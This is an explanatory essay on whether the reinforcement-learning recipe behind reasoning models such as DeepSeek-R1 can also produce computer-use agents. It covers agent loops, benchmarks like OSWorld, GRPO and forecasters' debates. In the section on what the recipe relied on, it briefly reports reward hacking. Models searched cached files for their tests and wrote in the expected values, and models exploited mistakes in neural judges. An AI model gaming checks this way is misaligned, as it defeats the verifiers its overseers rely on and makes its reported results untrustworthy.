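# Can the methods that gave language models reasoning also give them computer use?

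## What is computer use, and what is being asked about it?

In computer use, an AI model operates ordinary software through the interface built for people. The model receives pictures of a screen and returns mouse clicks and keystrokes, which another program carries out. These models are language models, the large neural networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and most can now take in images as well as text. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a model trained for this work (*Computer-Using Agent*, 2025). By late 2026 computer use was an ordinary product feature. GitHub (2026) added it to its programming assistant, Copilot, in October, and Google began giving it to paying users of its Mac app in November (Levytam, *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*, 2026).

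Language models recently learned to reason through hard problems in mathematics and programming. Developers took models already trained on a large amount of text and trained them somewhat further on problems whose answers a program can check. Since 2025, researchers and forecasters have disputed whether the same method will produce models that do long tasks on a computer.

### One small task from start to finish

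*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, illustrates how computer use works with a spreadsheet example. An Excel file open in a web browser lists purchases of paper, ink and tape for May and June. The May column has a total, 184, but cell C5, where the June total belongs, is empty. The agent's task is to fill it in and save the file.

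1. A program takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model together with the instruction.
2. The model outputs a request to click at the point (210, 237), which lies inside cell C5. The program performs the click and Excel selects the cell.
3. The model outputs keystrokes: 200, then Enter. Nobody supplied that sum, so the model had to read 130, 52 and 18 off the picture and add them.
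4. A new screenshot shows whether the figure is in the right place and whether Excel has saved the file, which the web version does on its own.
5. The model outputs "finish", and the attempt is over.

A program with no AI model in it then opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

The model never operates the machine directly. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the developer's program receives each request from the model, translates it into a real action, captures the result and sends it back. The model can choose among 17 actions, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting, and zooming in on text too small to read. It gives positions in screenshot pixels, counted from the top left corner. If the program has shrunk a 2,560-pixel-wide screen to a 1,280-pixel-wide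 screenshot, it must double the model's coordinates before clicking, or the clicks will land in the wrong place.

The model may also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click would go into whatever was selected. The cycle ends when the model requests no further action or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's documentation describe essentially the same loop. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests explicitly instructing it to take and assess a screenshot after each step.

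A model that runs in such a loop, observing, acting and observing the result until it ends the task, is an *agent*. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put the loop into standard notation. At step $t$ the computer is in some state $s_t$, which includes every process running on it. The agent gets only a partial view, the observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot. Given that and the instruction $i$, it draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi$, called its policy:

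$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

The record of a whole attempt, $\tau = ((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \dots)$, is a trajectory or *rollout*. The policy in this basic form has no memory, which is enough for cell C5 but little else. An agent that reads an amount in one window and needs it in another must also keep its earlier observations. The difference between $s_t$ and $o_t$ also causes trouble, because much of what decides success may not be on the screen at that moment.

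### Screens, code and mixtures of the two

The task doesn't require clicking, since a model with access to the file could write 200 into C5 with a few lines of Python and never open Excel. Sager and colleagues sort the possible actions into four types: mouse and keyboard; direct access to parts of the interface by their identifiers (such as the page source code's name for the "Submit" button, wherever it sits on the screen); ready-made commands such as "send email"; and executable code. A coarser division is enough here: pure screen control, code tools, and mixtures of the two.

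Artificial Analysis tested models on 52 office tasks using only screen control, with no text from inside the documents and no access to the files. It then ran the same tasks with code tools in place of the browser. The best models scored two or three points higher with code, at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 through the browser and $0.94 with code.

Many agents therefore mix the two. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a research system, lets a model click, drag and run typed commands in the same virtual machine. OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-5.4 to move between short scripts and visual interaction. Models left to choose differ a good deal in how much they use each method. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programmatic interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on code and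 37% on the screen. These shares are rough because they come from one run per model.

A score on a computer-use test may depend heavily on programming skill. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test of short desktop tasks. It judged that about 15% need only a terminal (a window for typed commands) and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in a further 30%. Programming was among the first skills that developers trained with problems whose answers can be checked. If an agent does office work by writing scripts, that is good evidence that the earlier success with programming extends to office work, but weaker evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar screen.

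Some programs can only be operated through the screen, though. GitHub offers computer use partly for old or purely graphical programs that have no command line and no application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program can control another. OpenAI likewise argued in 2025 that an agent that works through the screen can in principle use any program a person can.

A lot of work passes through such programs, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that more than 90% of workers in the European Union use digital devices in their jobs, including people who only carry a phone. EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse* (2025), a survey from spring 2025, found that 61% used desktop computers. Belga News Agency's *1 in 4 workers spends all day behind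 a screen, survey shows* cites EU labour force figures showing that nearly 30% spent all or most of the working day on digital devices in 2022. The last figure is probably the closest to the work that computer use could take over, but it does not separate software with an API from software without one.

### Two minutes or two hours

A task's *horizon* is its length, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person needs. Filling in cell C5, for example, takes a person a few seconds. Most published results on computer use concern tasks with short horizons. The median task in the OSWorld benchmark takes a person about two minutes. Epoch AI gives a typical example that needs six actions. A picture is already open in an image editor, and the task is to fill the background layer with green without changing the object.

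*OSWorld 2.0*, the successor test, has 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the older test. In one task, the agent has to complete an expense claim by following a PDF guide and using an old reimbursement website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user.

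Almost none of the clicks in that claim are harder than the click on C5. But the agent also has to keep track of facts and constraints across hundreds of actions and notice when one of those facts or constraints has changed. Part of the dispute is whether this is a new ability or more of the old one.

Long tasks also need a different kind of scoring. *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task. The *strict score* is the share of tasks in which an agent gets everything right, and the *partial score* is the average credit it earns across the checkpoints. An expense claim that is 90% correct gets a high partial score, but an accounts department may still reject it.

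Familiarity matters as well as length. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks or software that the training did not include. An agent that has trained for months on one spreadsheet program may not be able to use another, so a test score is hard to interpret without knowing which programs the agent trained on.

### The ingredients and the question

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Patel said developers already had a base model, scaffolding, post-training and reinforcement learning. The dispute is over whether these are enough.

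A *base model* is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by a large group of experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model may have been trained on many explanations of how Excel works without ever having had to click on a cell.

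The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model. In the spreadsheet example, it took the screenshots and performed the clicks. On longer tasks, it may also supply memory, code tools or a second model that checks the work. Developers can change it without retraining anything.

*Post-training* is all the training that comes after pretraining. In much of it, the model learns by imitating examples of work done well, such as recordings of a person filling in forms.

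*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is part of post-training, but Patel lists it separately, which makes sense because most of the argument is about it. In RL, the model makes many attempts at a task, a *verifier* scores each one, and training adjusts the model to act more as it did in the better attempts. This happens in an *environment*, which consists of the software, its starting state, the task and the verifier. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the companies that supply them, describe an environment built around a copy of Excel. The model has to make a pivot table, and a program compares the result with a reference solution. The program that checked cell C5 could also serve as a verifier.

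If every attempt fails, they all earn the same score, and RL has no better attempts to reinforce. A model's *prior*, meaning what it already tends to do before RL, determines how often early attempts succeed, and so whether RL can begin.

The question is whether RL on checkable tasks, applied to base models and scaffolds like today's, will produce agents that can do long and varied work on a computer, or whether such work needs data, training signals or ideas that this approach lacks. People often ask whether computer use will be "unlocked" the way reasoning was, but "unlocked" can mean two different things.

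One version of the question is whether the base model can nearly use a computer already, so that a little extra training would bring the ability out. Patel suggested that it can. Patel estimated that turning a base model into a competent chatbot had taken about 1% more computation. Reasoning had also taken a small fraction of the total, so Patel asked why computer use should be different.

One possible answer is that the same kind of training works for computer use, but only with enormous amounts of practice and computation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) took a position close to this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They noted that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from China, had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each is roughly six years of continuous human effort. They expected reinforcement learning (RL) to yield skills that adapt quickly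 to new tasks once developers used about as much computation for it as for pretraining. They estimated that this would require practice tasks worth around 10,000 years of human time, more than a thousand times what DeepSeek-R1 used, though they said the estimate was good only to an order of magnitude.

So a person can consistently answer yes in the costly sense and no in the cheap one. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said that building a single practice task costs $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the messaging program. Someone who answers yes may also expect limits. Barnett and colleagues doubted that even training on this scale would automate all labour, though they were writing about RL in general, with rebuilding existing software as their main proposed exercise.

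In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu also argued that reasoning looks like a small step only to someone who already has the base model, the chips and the years of engineering beneath it. In 2015 the same step would have been close to impossible. Agency might likewise look simple in hindsight and still take years to reach. The 1% measures only the last step, so a forecast must also account for how much remains to be built before that step is possible.

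The two senses call for different evidence. If agents trained by RL become good at long computer tasks, that supports the sense that allows any amount of training. It supports the sense that allows only a little training if little was used, and developers rarely publish the amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names this lack of public information as the main gap in what outsiders know about how these systems are developed. More is known about reasoning, since outsiders could at least estimate how much practice and computation went into DeepSeek-R1.

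## How was reasoning unlocked?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a *chain of thought*, a long working in ordinary text where it can break a problem into steps, catch a mistake or try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's results on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 problems, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o.

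OpenAI credited o1's reasoning to large-scale RL on the chain of thought. It published two graphs, but not the algorithm, the number of training problems or the amount of computation used. In one graph, accuracy rose smoothly with the computation spent on RL. In the other, it rose smoothly with the time the model spent thinking about each question. *o1 a technical primer* infers from the announcement that any search o1 does through possible lines of reasoning takes place in the text it writes, not in a separate program.

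The method became public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning models and described their training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Sixteen attempts at a time

The simplest case is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model, with no worked examples to imitate. One step of its training went like this:

1. The training program picked 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 separate answers to each. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the 16 answers differed.
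2. A verifier made of fixed rules marked each answer. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places.
3. The program compared each answer with the others to the same question.
4. It adjusted the network to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

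The third step gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. A rare success therefore pulls much harder than a common one. An older algorithm, PPO, judges whether an answer beat expectations by training a second network of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the cost of that network.

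The fourth step changes the model so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Increasing $\rho_i$ raises the objective when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the benefit of moving a good answer's ratio above $1+\varepsilon$, or a bad one's below $1-\varepsilon$, in a single update. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

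Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so training reinforces a correct answer's useless detours as much as its key step. Each attempt therefore provides very little information. In an interview by Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken said that a model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, but in RL it may get one signal after a whole game or problem.

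### Why the starting point matters

A group in which all 16 answers fail teaches the model nothing about correctness, and neither does one in which all 16 succeed. Only a mixed group does. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups expected among 32 such questions |
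|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 97.2% | 31.1 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 4.8 |

A model that solves a type of problem one time in five learns from nearly every group of attempts, while one that solves it one time in a thousand learns from fewer than 2% of them. Neither model needs to be good at the task to learn, but the second needs around sixty times as many groups to get a useful one. To have an even chance of seeing both a success and a failure in the same group, it would need groups of about 700 attempts.

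R1-Zero's base model already succeeded often enough to learn from its own attempts. It solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems, and a question with that success rate gives a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, 93% of the time. The 15.6% is an average, so some problems were surely far below it. As training makes the model reliable on easier problems, its success rate on harder ones rises from near zero, and they begin to yield mixed groups too.

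Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling up RL at Anthropic, described the same thing to Patel in terms of learning curves. In RL papers from around 2017, the curves stay flat for a long time while the agent learns the basic mechanics of its world, then rise sharply. Language models mostly skip the flat part because pretraining has already taught them enough to earn some reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that early trials of reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), produced no meaningful gain on the AIME, a mathematics exam. These models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. But DeepSeek also got reinforcement learning to work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the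 ordinary post-trained version. What a model already knows about the subject probably matters at least as much as its size.

The web pages in the pretraining data for DeepSeek's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could have learned some of its reasoning ability from them. The smaller model, Qwen2-Math-7B, settles that doubt because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have learned from o1 transcripts.

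### What R1-Zero gained and what it cost

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody told it to think for longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared now and then between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

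R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, and its reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in several stages, alternating RL with imitation of edited examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, only two points more than R1-Zero, so RL alone had produced nearly all of the mathematical gain. Memorised answers can't explain much of that gain, because R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after training.

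DeepSeek put the RL for R1-Zero at 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), or about $202,000 at rental prices, and all the extra training for R1 at $294,000. Neither figure includes the base model, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 512 answers per step, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during RL. If they averaged the roughly 8,800 tokens that the finished R1 used on a contest problem, they totalled 47 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the pretraining total. RL's share of chip time was probably higher, since generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Still, this case fits Patel's remark that reasoning took only a small fraction of the total computation.

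The number of problems was also modest. DeepSeek lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bugs to fix, though its count of training steps implies closer to 200,000 questions in total. Barnett and colleagues, whose forecast called for 10,000 years' worth of practice tasks, assumed 600,000 mathematics problems. They seem to have used the number of worked solutions that R1 imitated at a later stage, roughly 600,000, instead of the number of problems. If so, RL on reasoning used much less practice material than their comparison assumes.

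These were the proportions at the beginning. In the 2025 interview, Patel recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that developers were spending about $1 million on RL when a base model cost hundreds of millions. Douglas said this was because it is better to get the algorithm right before committing a large budget, and that everyone was now scaling up. OpenAI had already used ten times as much computation for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. The leading developers do not seem to have published RL's share for their 2026 models. It has almost certainly risen well above 1%, but it could now be a tenth of the total or half.

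### A thousand worked examples

Two experiments from early 2025 suggested that reasoning could be unlocked with even less training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no RL. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing model that could solve 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, to imitate 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, the model solved 15 of the 30.

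They then added budget forcing. Whenever the model tried to stop thinking, the program replaced the stop signal with "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised the score from 15 to 17. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the apparent benefit of longer thinking came mainly from the other half of the procedure, in which the program cuts thinking short and the score falls. A gain of two problems is also weak evidence that budget forcing helps. The earlier rise from 8 to 15 does not depend on it.

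*LIMO* (2025) reached 57.1% on the AIME with 817 examples. It proposes that a model needs only a few demonstrations to reason well if pretraining has given it enough knowledge of the subject and the demonstrations show good reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from the 1,000-example result that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained network.

The *s1* training data fits this reading, since only 53.6% of its thousand solutions were correct by the researchers' own grading. A model can learn from such solutions to write out steps, check them and go back, but it can hardly learn much mathematics when nearly half are wrong. Douglas gave a similar explanation for reports that models can learn from a single example. In Douglas's account, the example teaches the model to backtrack and to format its answer, which earns the first rewards.

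But someone first had to build the reasoning model that wrote the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues also selected the thousand questions from about 59,000, choosing hard and varied ones. Training on a random thousand gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the chosen thousand. More examples did help when a stronger model wrote them. DeepSeek trained a base model of the same size on 800,000 examples from R1, and it reached 72.6%.

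DeepSeek also ran RL directly on that 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps, but the model scored only 47.0%. For a model of this size, training it to imitate a stronger model worked better than a long run of RL. A developer with no stronger model to imitate has to rely on RL.

### Does the training add ability, or only reliability?

If a thousand examples can bring out reasoning, perhaps RL also only brings out abilities the model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using a measure called *pass@k*. A model makes $k$ attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all.

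One study compared base models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning (RL), mostly from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, where one correct answer was enough, the base models overtook them on every mathematical test. On one of these tests, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

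A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. RL raises A to 60% but lowers B to 0.01%. The average pass@1 rises from 3% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model also solves A, but its chance of solving B is under 3%.

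Some of the base models' correct answers could have been lucky guesses. Since AIME answers run from 0 to 999, a program guessing at random would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base models' working on the hardest problems those models had solved. For 24 of 25 problems in one set, and 5 of 6 from the AIME, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible. On two AIME problems, the base model gave high probability to the answers its RL-trained version wrote, which is a small sample but consistent with the other findings. They concluded that RL had made the models more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, but had not extended the range of problems they could solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one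 did extend that range.

When Patel raised the study with Douglas, he replied that it had tested Llama and Qwen models with an amount of RL that was probably nowhere near the computation spent on pretraining. Douglas regards computation as a fair proxy for how much new knowledge training adds. The study is open to this objection because Yue and colleagues left it to future work whether more RL would overtake the base model. DeepMind's programs for Go and chess learned from reward alone to play better than any human, so nothing in RL itself rules out new ability. But board games are a weaker precedent than they seem because, as Douglas said in the same conversation, one side always wins, so there is always a reward to learn from. A program attempting a proof far beyond its ability may never earn a reward.

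Later experiments mostly suggest that RL brings out abilities a model already has but can also improve its reasoning somewhat. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right after it. The model before RL could solve 60% of them within four attempts and all 29 within 64. Much of what it learned from short RL training was how to format an answer. However, when the experimenters trained for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they count as a modest but real gain in reasoning. The crossover still appears in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Because the pass@1 gain was small, this result is weak evidence about heavy RL training.

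*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems, whereas the earlier work had tracked averages. During RL, a fair number of problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. A larger number that the base model could solve became unsolvable, so the total fell and hid the gains. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, so the losses come at least partly from how people usually run the training.

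In *Ring-Zero*, the largest published test, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied DeepSeek's approach to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, which Yue and colleagues' account does not predict. It then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call these phases discovery and sharpening. Some of the early rise may be formatting again, since a base model rarely shows its working without training. Tang and colleagues also argue that RL can't supply a concept or proof technique that pretraining left out, but they report no experiment testing this. Their comparison of model sizes is better supported. The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a model about a tenth of the size, trained the same way, reached only 71.7% after 5,200.

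This dispute is partly about words. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it will fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time, so no such test can separate a missing ability from a very rare one. RL can also make a rare step common, which lets the model try things that depend on that step and that the base model would almost never have reached. The difference between a correct answer once in 200 attempts and one nearly every time is most of what matters to users, because outside a test there is often no verifier to pick out the good attempt.

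In all the experiments, the result depended heavily on the base model. Nobody has shown that RL can teach a language model a subject it knew nothing about. RL could "unlock" reasoning quickly because the base models already had much of the ability.

### What the recipe relied on

Mathematics and programming contests met four conditions that computer use may or may not meet.

The model had a usable prior. Its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, so it succeeded often enough at the start to produce groups of attempts with both successes and failures. The same algorithm achieved almost nothing where the prior was too weak, as in DeepSeek's early trials with small models.

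Answers were easy to check, and the checks were hard to fool. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. It also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit the judges' mistakes during long training. R1's final stage did use such judges for helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Fixed rules are safer, but models can exploit them too. Douglas described models that searched cached files for the tests their code would face, then wrote in the expected values. On their harder problems, where a correct answer can take many forms, Tang and colleagues had to replace fixed rules with a language model that compared each answer with a reference solution.

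Attempts were short and consisted only of text, so a developer could run thousands side by side, and a failed attempt left nothing to clean up. Testing a change to real software takes much longer, which slowed training so much that DeepSeek did little RL on such tasks. R1's lead over DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot, built on the same base model, was smaller on these tasks than in math. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against the chatbot's 42.0%. On the AIME, a math contest, the scores were 79.8% and 39.2%.

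There were also many problems with known answers, written for students over decades of contests and exams. They ranged from routine to nearly impossible. That range matters as much as the number of problems, because a model stops learning from a problem once it always solves it. Tang and colleagues found that two-thirds of the mathematics problems they had collected needed only a short answer, and that too many easy ones stalled the training. They had to add harder ones as the model improved.

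## Why expect computer use to follow reasoning, and why doubt it?

The case that computer use will come as quickly as reasoning did is an argument by analogy. Patel put it to Erdil and Besiroglu in a few sentences during the April 2025 interview. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Pretraining on the internet gives a base model a wide range of knowledge and skill, much of which stays hidden until someone trains the model a little further.
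2. About 1% more computation turned base models into competent chatbots.
3. Reasoning also looked complicated beforehand, and it also took about 1%.
4. Doing long tasks on a computer is an ability of the same kind.
5. So it should also need only a little extra training.

Patel's percentages were rough, but DeepSeek's figures for R1 are similar. The main disagreement was over whether long computer tasks belong in the same category as chat and reasoning.

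Patel had several reasons to expect computer use to follow reasoning. One came from the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who calls such steps "unhobblings". On this view, a language model is already a small general intelligence, and its developers hold it back by training it only on text, never showing it the inside of Slack or Gmail, and giving it only a few minutes' worth of background on a job. Removing these restrictions ought to be easier than creating a new ability. Patel also thought reasoning had turned out to be surprisingly simple, since much of it seemed to come from a model learning to write something like "wait, let's go back", and that agency might be simple in the same way. Finally, Patel said that the other things people do on computers are made up of tasks like booking a flight.

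Erdil expected agents to book flights by the end of 2025 but didn't think this would settle much. By analogy, everything people do in the world consists of simple body movements, and the difficulty lies in combining them.

There was also some evidence that models could not act on what they knew. In a podcast a month earlier, Erdil and Barnett discussed Operator, OpenAI's first computer-use product. Barnett had found that it kept rereading the same content and sometimes could not reach the next page because the button did not say "Next". He thought a language model would probably have given a sensible answer if asked what to click. Erdil described a puzzle that did not involve a screen. One of several numbered files contains a password, opening a file costs a dollar, and if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, but reasoning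 models opened files at random until they found it.

Both sides can use these examples. A model that has the knowledge but doesn't act on it is roughly what we should expect to see before an ability is unhobbled, and RL reinforces the attempts in which the model does act on what it knows. "All it's got to do is plug the explicit knowledge to its actions," Patel said of a similar case, in which Claude got stuck in a Pokémon game it could explain. Erdil asked whether that was easy. We can't tell from the failures of early 2025, which show that a gap existed but not how much training it would take to close.

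Nobody in these conversations was neutral. Erdil and Besiroglu had just founded Mechanize, and Patel disclosed that he was an angel investor in it. The company mainly builds practice environments and tests for programming agents (智东西, *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年*, 2026), so it gains if developers believe that RL works but needs far more practice material. It gains nothing obvious from its founders' view that full automation is decades away. Patel argued against the founders despite his investment. Sholto Douglas, the most confident person on the other side, worked at Anthropic, which sells computer use. Some of these interests have since changed. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize staff, and that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August. Erdil was a researcher there too by November, when Patel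 interviewed him again in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

### Easy in hindsight

To support the objection that the 1% counts only the last step, Besiroglu listed the earlier steps. Someone who set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have had to train on tens of thousands of chips and solve new engineering problems at every tenfold increase in scale. They would have needed tens of trillions of tokens of text. They would also have had to make the model fast, partly through distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), because practice attempts take so long and users would not want a model that writes two tokens a second.

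Patel replied that 2015 is the wrong comparison because researchers then had no base to start from, whereas now they have a pretrained model and working methods for training it further. Perhaps language models were the main thing missing, and the remaining work is connecting other components to them.

Besiroglu's list doesn't show that anything is missing now, but Besiroglu also named three capabilities that might be: coherence over very long tasks, agency and autonomy, and a full understanding of images and other media. Finding out whether today's models lack these requires testing them, because an argument about 2015 can't show it.

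Two months later Patel had become more doubtful. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel bet against reliable computer use by the end of 2026 and gave three reasons. The first two were that practice attempts on long tasks take hours and that there is no large stock of recorded computer use to pretrain on. The third was close to Besiroglu's. DeepSeek's training procedure looks simple, yet by Patel's count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. (It took about eighteen months, from March 2023 to September 2024.) Patel argued that if training a model on maths and code problems with checkable answers took that long to get working, computer use should take longer, because it is a harder problem with less data.

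Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives a smaller example in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. o3 can use tools while reasoning, which o1-preview could not do. McGrew says the team already knew it wanted this while training o1. He counts it among the easy improvements, though it was hard to implement and took six months to finish and release.

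These delays amount to months or a few years. They make computer use unlikely by next quarter, but they give no reason to think the method will fail. Patel conceded that the base model might already have a good prior for computer use and that there are now many more researchers and chips, so "it might even out".

### AlphaZero and the first reward

Erdil and Besiroglu cited AlphaZero as a reason to think the reasoning recipe might disappoint developers who try it on agency. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Around 2020, Besiroglu said, someone could have called it a miniature general intelligence that only needed training on text and some context, but that would not have worked. Erdil recalled that people did try the approach on mathematics and other domains, without much success.

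AlphaZero is a fair comparison because it had much of what people now admire in language models. It explored, had no obvious ceiling, and used one algorithm for several games. Patel raised the objection with Douglas in May 2025 and asked why language models should be different.

Douglas answered that RL is unusually well suited to two-player games in which both sides see the whole board. Real-world tasks are harder to specify, and a program needs a general grasp of language and the world before it can get a first reward on them. AlphaZero, he said, "didn't ever have the first rung to pull on". Trenton Bricken added that the same had been true of chatbots. Before GPT-3 or GPT-4, models could not write coherently enough for people to say which answers they preferred, so training on those preferences could not begin.

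The spreadsheet task from earlier makes the difference concrete. Suppose a program with no prior knowledge clicks once at random and then presses four random keys. Cell C5 covers perhaps one part in 800 of the screen, and a keyboard has about 50 relevant keys. The chance of clicking the cell and then typing 2, 0, 0 and Enter is

$$\frac{1}{800}\times\left(\frac{1}{50}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

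If only one attempt in five billion succeeded, RL would almost never have a success to reinforce, but a language model that can read the sheet and add three numbers may succeed on its first try.

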